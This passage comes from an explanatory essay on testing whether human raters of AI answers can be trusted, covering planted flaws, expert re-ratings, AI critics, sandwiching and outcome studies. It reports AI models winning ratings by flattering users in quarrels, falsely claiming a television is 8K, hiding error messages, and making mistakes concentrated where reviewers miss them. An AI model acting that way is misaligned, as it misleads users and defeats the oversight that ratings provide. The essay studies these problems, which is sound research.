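Hosking and colleagues, like Wu and Aji, used models available in 2023. Newer models are less likely to make obvious errors, so the size of these effects may have changed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrote scientific ideas in different styles while preserving their content, and found that style biased language models' evaluations of them. It doesn't show how people would rate the same ideas.

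### Leike's targeted perturbations

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted to test human judgement on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. An answer key for such tasks rarely exists. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, described a way around this, which he credited to William Saunders:

1. Take a real prompt and the answer that a model gave. The answer need not be perfect.
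2. Introduce a flaw that makes the answer worse but is hard to notice.
3. Choose the original or the flawed version at random and show only that one to a rater.
4. Ask the rater to find the flaw, and count how often raters succeed.

Raters see one version at a time because a rater who saw both could find the flaw by comparing them. Leike mainly wanted to compare ways of helping raters, such as giving some of them an AI assistant. Running the test without such help measures how well raters find flaws on their own.

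In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used summaries that people had written to be misleading. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to find bugs in code.

The method still depends on someone correctly judging that the flawed version is worse. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) raised the concern that an AI that wrote the flaws might persuade people that a harmless change was damaging. Leike answered that a person can verify the stated reason, which is much easier than finding the flaw unaided. He conceded that this check does not provide true ground truth, but thought it could justify a lot of confidence.

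An audience member at Leike's talk said that an edit may leave traces, so a rater could detect the change without understanding what was wrong with the answer. Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) called the planted flaws "tampers" and warned that results depend heavily on which flaws the experimenter chooses and that it is hard to make them natural.

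### A protocol for testing raters

A developer who wants to run this test on ordinary preference ratings has to choose the flaws, their number and a pass mark. Planting several kinds of flaw and reporting the results for each separately makes sense, because an average could hide a complete failure to notice one kind. Each flaw also needs a harmless edit of about the same size for comparison, because raters who mark down both are reacting to the editing.

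| Kind of flaw | Planted version | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Replace a real study with one that does not exist | Replace it with another real study that supports the claim |
| Wrong figure | Change a dose or a date enough to matter | Give the same figure in another form |
| Missing warning | Delete a caution that the reader needs | Delete a sentence that repeats an earlier one |
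| Bad reasoning | Insert a step that does not follow | Reword a valid step |
| Overstatement | Present weak evidence as settled | Reword the claim at the same strength |

One hundred flaws of each kind would be a reasonable start. Someone other than the writer should confirm that each flaw makes the answer worse for the person who asked, and the developer should drop any disputed flaws.

Four raters then compare each version (original, flawed or harmlessly edited) with the same answer from another model, under their usual pay, time limits and instructions. No rater sees two versions of the same answer. This gives 400 votes per version for each kind of flaw. If the original wins 50% of its votes and the flawed version 40%, the drop is nearly three standard errors, treating the votes as independent. The whole test takes 6,000 votes, which would cost £1,800 before fees at the £0.30 a pair that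 Hosking and colleagues paid for overall ratings. Writing 500 good flaws might well cost more.

A vote cannot show whether a rater missed a flaw or noticed it and didn't mind. A separate group should therefore look for the flaws and say where they are, with one rater for each flawed answer. The groups need to be separate because looking for errors changes how people rate. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed the error reports more closely when the same people gave both.

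A detection rate below 50% is a natural definition of failure. If every rater has less than an even chance of noticing a flaw, most of a panel will usually miss it, and adding raters makes that more likely. With 100 flaws of one kind, raters clearly fail if they find 40 or fewer, because the 95% interval then lies entirely below 50%. They clearly pass if they find 60 or more, and anything from 41 to 59 means the test needs more flaws. A 50% threshold is far too lenient for a flaw such as a wrong medical dose, for which a developer might reasonably require 90%.

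Some flaws need a stricter test because they can win votes. Suppose that invented studies raise an answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points when the rater doesn't notice them, and lower it by 40 points when the rater does. If d is the detection rate, the average change is

10(1 − d) − 40d

Inventing studies has no net effect on votes at a detection rate of 20%. Below that rate, it wins votes, and training on those votes would encourage it. If being noticed lost only 10 points, inventing studies would win votes at any detection rate below 50%.

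A developer can measure this directly by having raters compare each of the two standing-desk answers, the one with invented studies and the honest one, against the same rival answer. If the answer with invented studies wins at least as many votes as the honest one, the ratings don't penalize this flaw, regardless of the detection rate.

Leike suggested that experimenters could discard the flaws that people find and keep only those they miss. This is useful for comparing AI assistants on hard cases, but it would make a pass mark for raters meaningless, because they would be almost certain to score badly on flaws that people had already missed.

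After raters vote, the developer can tell them about the flaws and ask whether they would change their choice. If most would, the original votes were mistakes by the raters' own standard, not differences in taste.

### Why failing tells more than passing

The method's main weakness is that it tests only flaws somebody thought to plant, which may be easier to spot than a trained model's mistakes, or just different. When Leike presented the results on misleading summaries, a listener asked whether the planted flaws were less subtle than those in the AI's own summaries. Leike acknowledged that people would introduce flaws that are not difficult to find.

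Training can make this mismatch worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI systems to do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates a system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones.

A small invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and raters catch 90% of the mistakes of nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth. A probe with equal numbers of each kind gives a detection rate of 82%. Now suppose that each round of training removes exactly the mistakes that raters catch. After two rounds, only 9% of the original mistakes remain, but nine-tenths of those are of the tenth kind. Raters now catch just 18% of the remaining mistakes, although the original probe would still give a detection rate of 82%.

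Passing a planted-error test is therefore weak evidence that raters are reliable, particularly after a lot of training against the same raters. Failing is much stronger evidence of a problem, because raters who miss a serious flaw planted by someone with no practice at fooling them will probably miss the same flaw when a model produces it. But failing shows only that raters miss that flaw, which may do no harm if the model never produces it or the developer catches it in some other way.

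As a next step, Leike proposed training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This would make the test harder, but not necessarily more realistic. Detectors built on deliberately misleading models have failed to transfer to models that became misleading through training on ratings.

Leike's perturbations include fixing a problem as well as adding one, so a developer can also run the probe in reverse. She corrects a mistake the model made and checks whether the corrected version gets better ratings. The flaw is then natural, but this only works for mistakes that somebody has already found.

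## Second ratings by people with more expertise, time or help

Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. To study those mistakes without an answer key, a researcher can ask an expert, someone with more time, or an ordinary rater with help to judge the same answers again. For the two standing-desk answers, the reviewer could be a librarian with an hour to look up citations. The share of verdicts that the reviewer reverses suggests a minimum error rate for the original raters, though this minimum depends on assumptions about the reviewer's own mistakes.

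### What a disagreement proves

Reviewers can make mistakes, just as an answer key can contain them. Let e be the share of pairs in which the original raters choose the worse answer, r the share in which the reviewers do, and c the share in which both do. If the two groups disagree on a share d of the pairs, then

e = d − r + 2c

The researcher observes only d, the rate at which the two groups disagree. The raters' error rate is at least d only if the raters share at least half of the reviewers' mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes that come from difficulty, since a flaw that escapes an expert with an hour will usually escape a crowd worker with three minutes. It is less plausible if the reviewers have a prejudice of their own, such as a professor's dislike of informal writing. Half of d is a safer minimum, because it requires only that the reviewers are no less accurate than the raters.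 The disagreement rate cannot exceed e + r, the sum of the two groups' error rates, so if r is no larger than e, then e is at least half of d. For example, if such groups disagree on 30% of pairs, the raters are wrong on at least 15%.

There is no corresponding maximum, because if the librarian also mistakes the invented studies for real ones, she will agree with the raters and her ratings won't reveal the error they share.

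Some disagreement is random error, so the researcher also needs a second group of ordinary raters to repeat the ratings under the original conditions. If this group disagrees with the original raters on 25% of pairs and the experts disagree with them on 30%, expertise explains little of the experts' disagreement. The direction of the reversals also matters. If experts overturn many more verdicts that favoured confident answers than verdicts that favoured modest ones, the error is probably systematic.

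Even when a true expert reverses a rating, the original rater wasn't necessarily wrong. A surgeon knows the risks of an operation better than her patient does, but she doesn't know how much risk the patient would accept to play tennis again.

### Professional translators against crowd workers

Machine translation researchers faced this problem before chatbots became popular. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues used ratings from bilingual crowd workers to claim that a system had matched human translators at translating Chinese news into English. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned the use of crowd workers, because the studies that supported it had tested older systems and their findings might not hold for better ones.

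In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess leading systems from a 2020 competition, along with several human translations. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater marks each error and labels its type and severity. A major error usually adds five points and a minor error adds one, so a lower score is better.

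To separate the effect of expertise from that of the scheme, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The table shows where each human translation ranked among the ten translations for its language pair:

| Human translation | Competition's ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
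|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, B | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The competition's scores correlated weakly with the MQM scores for English to German and negatively for Chinese to English. The negative correlation is largely due to the human translation that the competition ranked last. Among the eight machine systems, the two rankings agree on the order of 18 out of 28 pairs, which is somewhat better than chance, but one system ranked second in the competition and second-last under MQM.

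The competition is an imperfect test of expertise because its English-to-German raters included translators, and its Chinese-to-English crowd workers compared each translation with a human one instead of the original text. The two groups that used the 0–6 scale make a fairer comparison. For Chinese to English, the crowd gave all ten translations average scores between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals gave the two human translations averages of 4.34 and 4.29, and the best machine translation 4.03.

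The crowd's error also seems to be systematic. Crowd workers gave a low rank to the paraphrased German translation, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing one as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues took this as support for the assumption that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A developer who relied on such ratings would have a reason to make translations more literal.

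Professionals could have biases too, such as favoring the habits of their trade. But MQM requires them to mark the words that are wrong, so another bilingual reader can check their claims, and it gives no weight to purely subjective objections. This makes their judgments more credible than an expert's score alone.

### A second look

Professionals also miss errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators finished MQM error markings to revise, without saying who had made them. Translators who revised their own markings kept more than 80% of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Because the same person did both passes, a second look was enough to find errors the first had missed. Translators who revised a colleague's markings added 59% and 55% respectively, and deleted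 more than a fifth of the existing ones.

A reviewer who sees earlier marks may trust them too much. The researchers added false errors to some of the markings, and the translators left 13% of these false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. One translator left 79% of them unchanged.

Riley and colleagues had no ground truth, so they measured whether revision made separate groups of translators agree more. For English to German, agreement on which of two translations was better rose from about 0.57 to as much as 0.66 when both groups had revised their markings. Agreement would rise if the translators found real errors while revising, but also if a second look led them all to apply the same mistaken rule more consistently.

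### AI critics

Experts and extra hours are expensive, so several research groups have tried giving ordinary raters help from AI. Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to write critiques of summaries, then had paid raters look for flaws with or without eight of these critiques. For summaries written by the model, raters found flaws in 54% without the critiques and 78% with them, and the average rating was 5.6 out of 7 without the critiques and 4.9 with them.

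Help exposed more real flaws in the deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers had recorded the flaw they intended. Raters found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, so even aided raters missed more than half. The writers judged 73% of the unaided raters' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided raters', so there was little sign that help led raters to believe false criticisms.

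McAleese and colleagues tested their AI critic, CriticGPT, on two sets of faulty code. For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug, and checked that an AI critic sometimes missed it. The second set contained natural mistakes that a rater had already caught. CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On the natural mistakes, contractors preferred AI-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

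Because a rater had already caught all the mistakes in the second set, neither set contains natural mistakes that the original rater missed. To look for such mistakes, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly non-code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered their rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

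The critic found hundreds of errors this way, but not necessarily four times as many as a second person would. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged half of the answers, its help lowered the ratings of 12% of all the answers, twice the rate for an unaided second rater. If it flagged a quarter, the two rates are equal. A better control would have other contractors review the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. Some of the 24% may also be false alarms, because the critic reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Teams of a person and the critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

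A critic can also learn to miss the same flaws that the raters miss. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on data from the same pool of raters it later helped, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF on contractors' rankings of critiques. If those contractors see little value in warnings about citations, training will make CriticGPT less likely to give them. Suppose raters overlook a flaw in 20% of answers and the critic misses 90% of those cases. Even if the raters accept every correct warning, the second rating will reveal the overlooked flaw in only 2% of answers.

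Inserting bugs reduces this danger, because the contractor who ranks the critiques knows of at least one real bug and can rank the critique that finds it higher. This helps only with the kinds of bug that people insert. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and add new ones, and that consistent new biases could make RLHF worse.

### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

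*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of whether an AI assistant makes raters more accurate or just more inclined to agree with it. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and used labels from high-quality human raters as the answer key. The assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers were especially interested in the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

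| Who judged the sentences | All 1,918 | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 75.1% correct | 69.3% correct |
| Majority of unaided raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| One rater with search results and quotations | Not tested | 73.3% |
| Majority of raters with search results and quotations | Not tested | 84.5% |

The figures come from several rounds of ratings, so small differences between rows may reflect the raters' experience. The AI was more accurate than the people overall, but less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. Accepting the AI's verdicts where it was confident and leaving the other 280 sentences to unaided people gave 89.3% accuracy on the full set. Giving those people search results and quotations raised this to 91.3%.

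Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help on the uncertain sentences, and only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71% for unaided raters. But on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than unaided raters because they relied on the AI too much. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotations alone raised accuracy to 79% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no significant difference in either case.

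The benefit did not last into a later round, by which time practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped raters significantly, and the version of the assistant that also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters who worked alone. A researcher who treated those aided ratings as the better standard would have been judging more accurate ratings against less accurate ones. Researchers therefore need to test the help on questions with known answers before relying on it for questions without them.

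### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a more demanding test, called sandwiching, in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which a model's abilities lie between those of ordinary people and experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may use any tool or method, including the model itself, but may not consult the experts or anything they have written. When the ordinary people are satisfied, the experts judge the result.

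In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explained that experts have to stay out of the experiment until the end because the ordinary participants stand in for everyone who will one day supervise systems that no expert can check. If participants had expert advice, the experiment could not show whether a method works without it. At the end, the experts can identify where the participants went wrong, which will not be possible with those future systems.

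The team, mostly from Anthropic, then ran a simplified version with a chatbot and two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams. The other concerned stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% correct | 49% correct |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
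| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Talking with an unreliable model closed 55% of the gap between participants and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the reading. Bowman and colleagues made the task easier by using answer keys in place of experts and by showing participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in a real case. They also left out of the results two of the ten recruits, who had beaten the model without its help.

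In a full sandwiching experiment, the participants decide when the model's work is good enough, so false confidence would make them stop too early. When the researchers combined the participants' exam answers, weighting each by its confidence, 84 of the 100 combined answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were correct. Participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims because the claims sounded plausible and the participants knew too little about the subject to object.

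### Expert judgement in 2026

All of these designs need someone who can judge the work better than the original raters, and experts may find that harder as models improve. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, most of them computer scientists with doctorates, to compare long research reports from six AI systems, including OpenAI's Deep Research. The experts agreed with one another 55% of the time, compared with 68% and 84% in earlier studies of similar systems. They ranked three reports at a time and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set, so haste probably doesn't explain their disagreements.

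Agreement that low makes one expert's verdict weak evidence. If each comparison had one right answer and the experts' mistakes were independent, 55% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 66% of the time, so one verdict would shift even odds only to about 2 to 1. This calculation is only a guide, because the experts could declare ties and may have wanted different things from a report. Hwang and colleagues found that the experts' judgements were notably subjective and varied with the depth of their expertise in the question's topic.

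They concluded that overall preferences are best suited to comparing whole systems. Researchers who want to learn about a particular quality, such as whether citations support the claims, should ask experts about it directly. A narrow question also makes it easier to settle a disagreement when a second rating reverses the first, because two people who disagree about a citation can check the source together.

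Experts in some fields can evidently still find fault with leading models. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, reports that frontier models fall short of expert judgement. But organising the human work was so demanding that experts wrote ideal answers for only 33 of the 413 questions, which made some results harder to interpret. A comparison with 33 expert answers can reveal a large gap in quality but could easily miss a small one.

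## Outcome studies: what people rated well and what it did for them

An outcome study follows people for long enough to observe some of the consequences of an answer, and compares those with what people first thought of the answer. It can reveal faults that even an expert may miss when rating the answer, because they only show up later. For example, a rater can't check whether a letter to a landlord will succeed the way a librarian can check whether a citation is real, because the letter's success depends on how the landlord responds. The same is true of career advice, shopping recommendations and suggestions about how to handle a quarrel.

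### Accepted code and finished tasks

Programming suits this kind of study because tasks have a definite end and can be timed. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to work through short coding tasks on a website. Some worked without AI. The others had one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

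The website recorded how often people accepted a suggested completion and how often they copied code from a chat reply, two signs of approval that companies can easily collect from their own products. At the end, participants rated the model's helpfulness out of 10. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Completions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness |
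|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers seem to have saved time with the larger CodeLlama model but not with the smaller one. Yet they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions, copied less of its code and found it less helpful. A company choosing between the two by these measures would have picked the smaller model, even though programmers worked more slowly with it.

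Some of these differences could be due to chance. Chat users with the larger CodeLlama finished tasks about 23% faster than those with the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%), but neither acceptance rates nor copying rates differed significantly between the two models. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that approval rates did not reflect a real time saving, but weak evidence that approval was higher for the less useful model. None of the models significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

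Participants also had good reasons to dislike the larger CodeLlama. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others', and its completions often ignored the surrounding code. Disliking the wait is an error only if the programmer, or the company reading the acceptance rates, concludes that the model made the work slower.

GPT-3.5 did best of the three models on every measure of approval and outcome. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it laid out in the editor, then delete it, so Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the task times. In this case, waiting up to a minute made an easily collected measure of approval a better guide to outcomes.

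### Programmers who felt faster

People can misjudge an outcome even after they have lived through it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial run at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects each listed real tasks from a project they knew well and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to allow or forbid AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

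The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Before starting, the programmers expected S to be −24%. When they had finished, they estimated it at −20%. The measured value was +19%, for which METR (2026) later gave a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who saw a description of the trial but not its results, had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

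The programmers' forecasts of task times correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they were not simply bad at judging time. They misjudged how AI affected their speed, and this error had hardly shrunk after many hours of using AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and reading what the AI produced. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may have made it feel shorter. Programmers who value ease more than speed can reasonably prefer to use AI, even though they were wrong about the time.

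These programmers estimated how AI affected their speed, which is related to a preference rating but not the same. Someone could misjudge that effect and still pick the better of two AI answers every time. The trial is relevant to ratings because an AI developer might hope to fix them by asking users after the job is done. These programmers had finished the job, and on average they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

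The study's sixteen programmers worked on old, very large projects and are not typical of programmers in general. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising and thought AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also relied on the programmers' own records of time spent, though the programmers recorded each task separately and many of the records could be checked against screen recordings.

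The tools have changed since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

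METR believes the true saving is larger, because the people and tasks likely to benefit most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

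The 19% slowdown should therefore not be quoted as a fact about current tools. The second trial also does not show whether people still overestimate the benefit. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) noted that, to its knowledge, only the first trial had compared reported and measured effects for the same people.

The survey gives some reason for caution about self-reports. The median estimate from 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Both sets of estimates could be right, since AI may speed up work of little value, such as building an elaborate dashboard. But METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold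 gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the medians may not represent anyone else.

### Advice about quarrels

The benefit of personal advice can't be measured by timing a task, so researchers have to decide which consequence to measure. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured people's willingness to repair a quarrel. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum whose members had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version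 of GPT-4o instructed either to support them or to find fault with them.

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table shows how the supportive AI changed the average answers:

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
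| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People rated the supportive AI higher than the critical one, even though it left them less willing to apologise or make amends. They called both versions objective and fair about equally often, so they did not seem to notice that the supportive one was taking their side. The researchers also checked that the supportive version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

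This is good evidence that agreeing with people raises ratings, but weaker evidence that the agreement harmed them. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not find out whether anyone apologised. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The comparison was also lopsided, because the critical version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would have good reason to rate such an adviser low. Adding a third group with a balanced adviser would show whether people prefer flattery to good advice or only to an accusation. The researchers could also ask participants a month later whether they had made up with the other person.

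### Thumbs up, with and without regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next, they mostly measured the potential for these effects, using an AI classifier on 1.5 million conversations. The most common severe type, potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

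The researchers compared this potential with user approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This pattern held across subjects, so a tendency to rate relationship advice more generously than computer help does not fully explain it.

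A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the effect had actually happened. Where users had apparently come to believe something false, the share of thumbs up was again above average. In the larger collection, most such users kept their new beliefs, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. Where users had adopted a judgement or taken an action that was not their own, however, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Users in these conversations often expressed regret, as when someone came back to say "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted.

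Ratings and outcomes agreed when people had seen the consequence and disliked it before rating, and disagreed when people never realised anything was wrong. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used. The rest of the evidence is also limited, because people choose whether to rate, nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply, and a conversation that could have caused harm may not have caused any.

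Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, preferred disempowering replies as users apparently did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the reward model, so it neither favoured disempowering replies nor selected against them.

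### Rating after the consequences

When someone rates advice immediately, they are partly rating a forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out why that is a problem. In simplified form, an immediate rating follows

value expected now = sum over outcomes of (probability the person gives the outcome × its value)

The person estimates the probability of each outcome partly from the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can earn a better rating either by leading them to a better decision or by making them too hopeful about a bad one. If they rate the answer after the outcome is known, which the paper calls hindsight, only the better decision raises the rating.

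Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. One chatbot falsely tells her that a certain model is 8K. She is 90% sure that this is true, so she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. Another chatbot tells her that none of the sets is suitable, so she expects 0. If she rates the two answers immediately, she rates the false one 0.8 higher, but if she rates them after unpacking the television and finding that it isn't 8K, she rates the false one 1 lower.

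This resembles the case of the software assistant that hid its error messages, except that here the rater doesn't know what will happen later, rather than what has already happened. The false hope is part of the shared error b defined earlier, and learning the outcome removes it.

Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome of a purchase, because making people live with bad purchases to collect better ratings would be slow and possibly unethical. After the shopper decides, a second language model predicts what would probably happen, and the rater sees that prediction before rating. The prediction does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so exaggerating does not raise the chatbot's rating. The prediction can still be wrong, and it will leave out any harm the second model has no information about.

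Researchers trained two versions of a small open model, Llama-3-8b, as shop assistants. One learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people used one of the two versions in ten imaginary shopping scenarios. Each person had a requirement, asked the assistant about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

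| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | True value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received about the same immediate ratings, and the gap of 0.05 is well within chance for groups of 100. But the true value of people's decisions differed by more than five standard errors, and one assistant left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose between the two.

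Immediate ratings correlated with the true value of people's decisions for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, but showed no significant correlation for the other assistant. It is therefore risky to check ratings against outcomes for one model and then trust them for the next, which may be better at raising false hopes.

The study provides stronger evidence that people miss this fault than that their ratings cause it. The feedback used in training came from a larger language model playing the shopper, so real shoppers' ratings might have produced a more honest assistant. The researchers gave participants their requirements and collected the second ratings minutes after the first. People who bought nothing received no new information between ratings, so if an assistant had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, neither rating would have reflected the mistake.

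Delaying a rating only helps if the person learns something in the meantime. The shoppers changed their minds because somebody told them whether the television was 8K. The programmers in METR's first trial had used AI for many hours, but nobody had shown them their times, and the Claude users with new false beliefs mostly kept them. A developer who sends the survey a month later without telling people anything new may collect the same error. She needs to show them the outcome first, such as how long a task took or whether the cited study exists, or else measure it without asking them.

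### What outcomes cost

Outcomes are the most relevant standard for practical requests, because they are usually what the person wanted the answer for. But they also depend on luck. A tactful letter requesting a repair can fail because the landlord is stubborn, and a rude one can seem to work because the plumber was already coming. A single result is therefore weak evidence of a letter's quality. Researchers can even out this luck between groups by assigning letters at random, but they need many letters.

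Suppose letters from one model get the repair done 50% of the time, and letters from another 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about 1,560 letters from each model and has to find out what happened after each one was sent. If readers prefer the second model's letters 60% of the time, about 200 votes are enough to show it. This difference in effort is a large part of why developers use votes. The large sample required also means that an outcome study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

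Randomisation is harder when people care about what they receive, as METR found when programmers refused to work without AI. Comparing two AI models avoids some of this problem because everyone still gets help. It doesn't stop people from dropping out of contact, and tenants who were evicted may be harder to reach than tenants whose boiler was repaired.

Results also become outdated quickly, as those of METR's first trial did. No study of practical length would detect the slowest harms, such as Wentworth's example of leaded petrol. Other harms affect people outside the study. When Cheng and colleagues asked about making amends, they questioned only one side of each quarrel.

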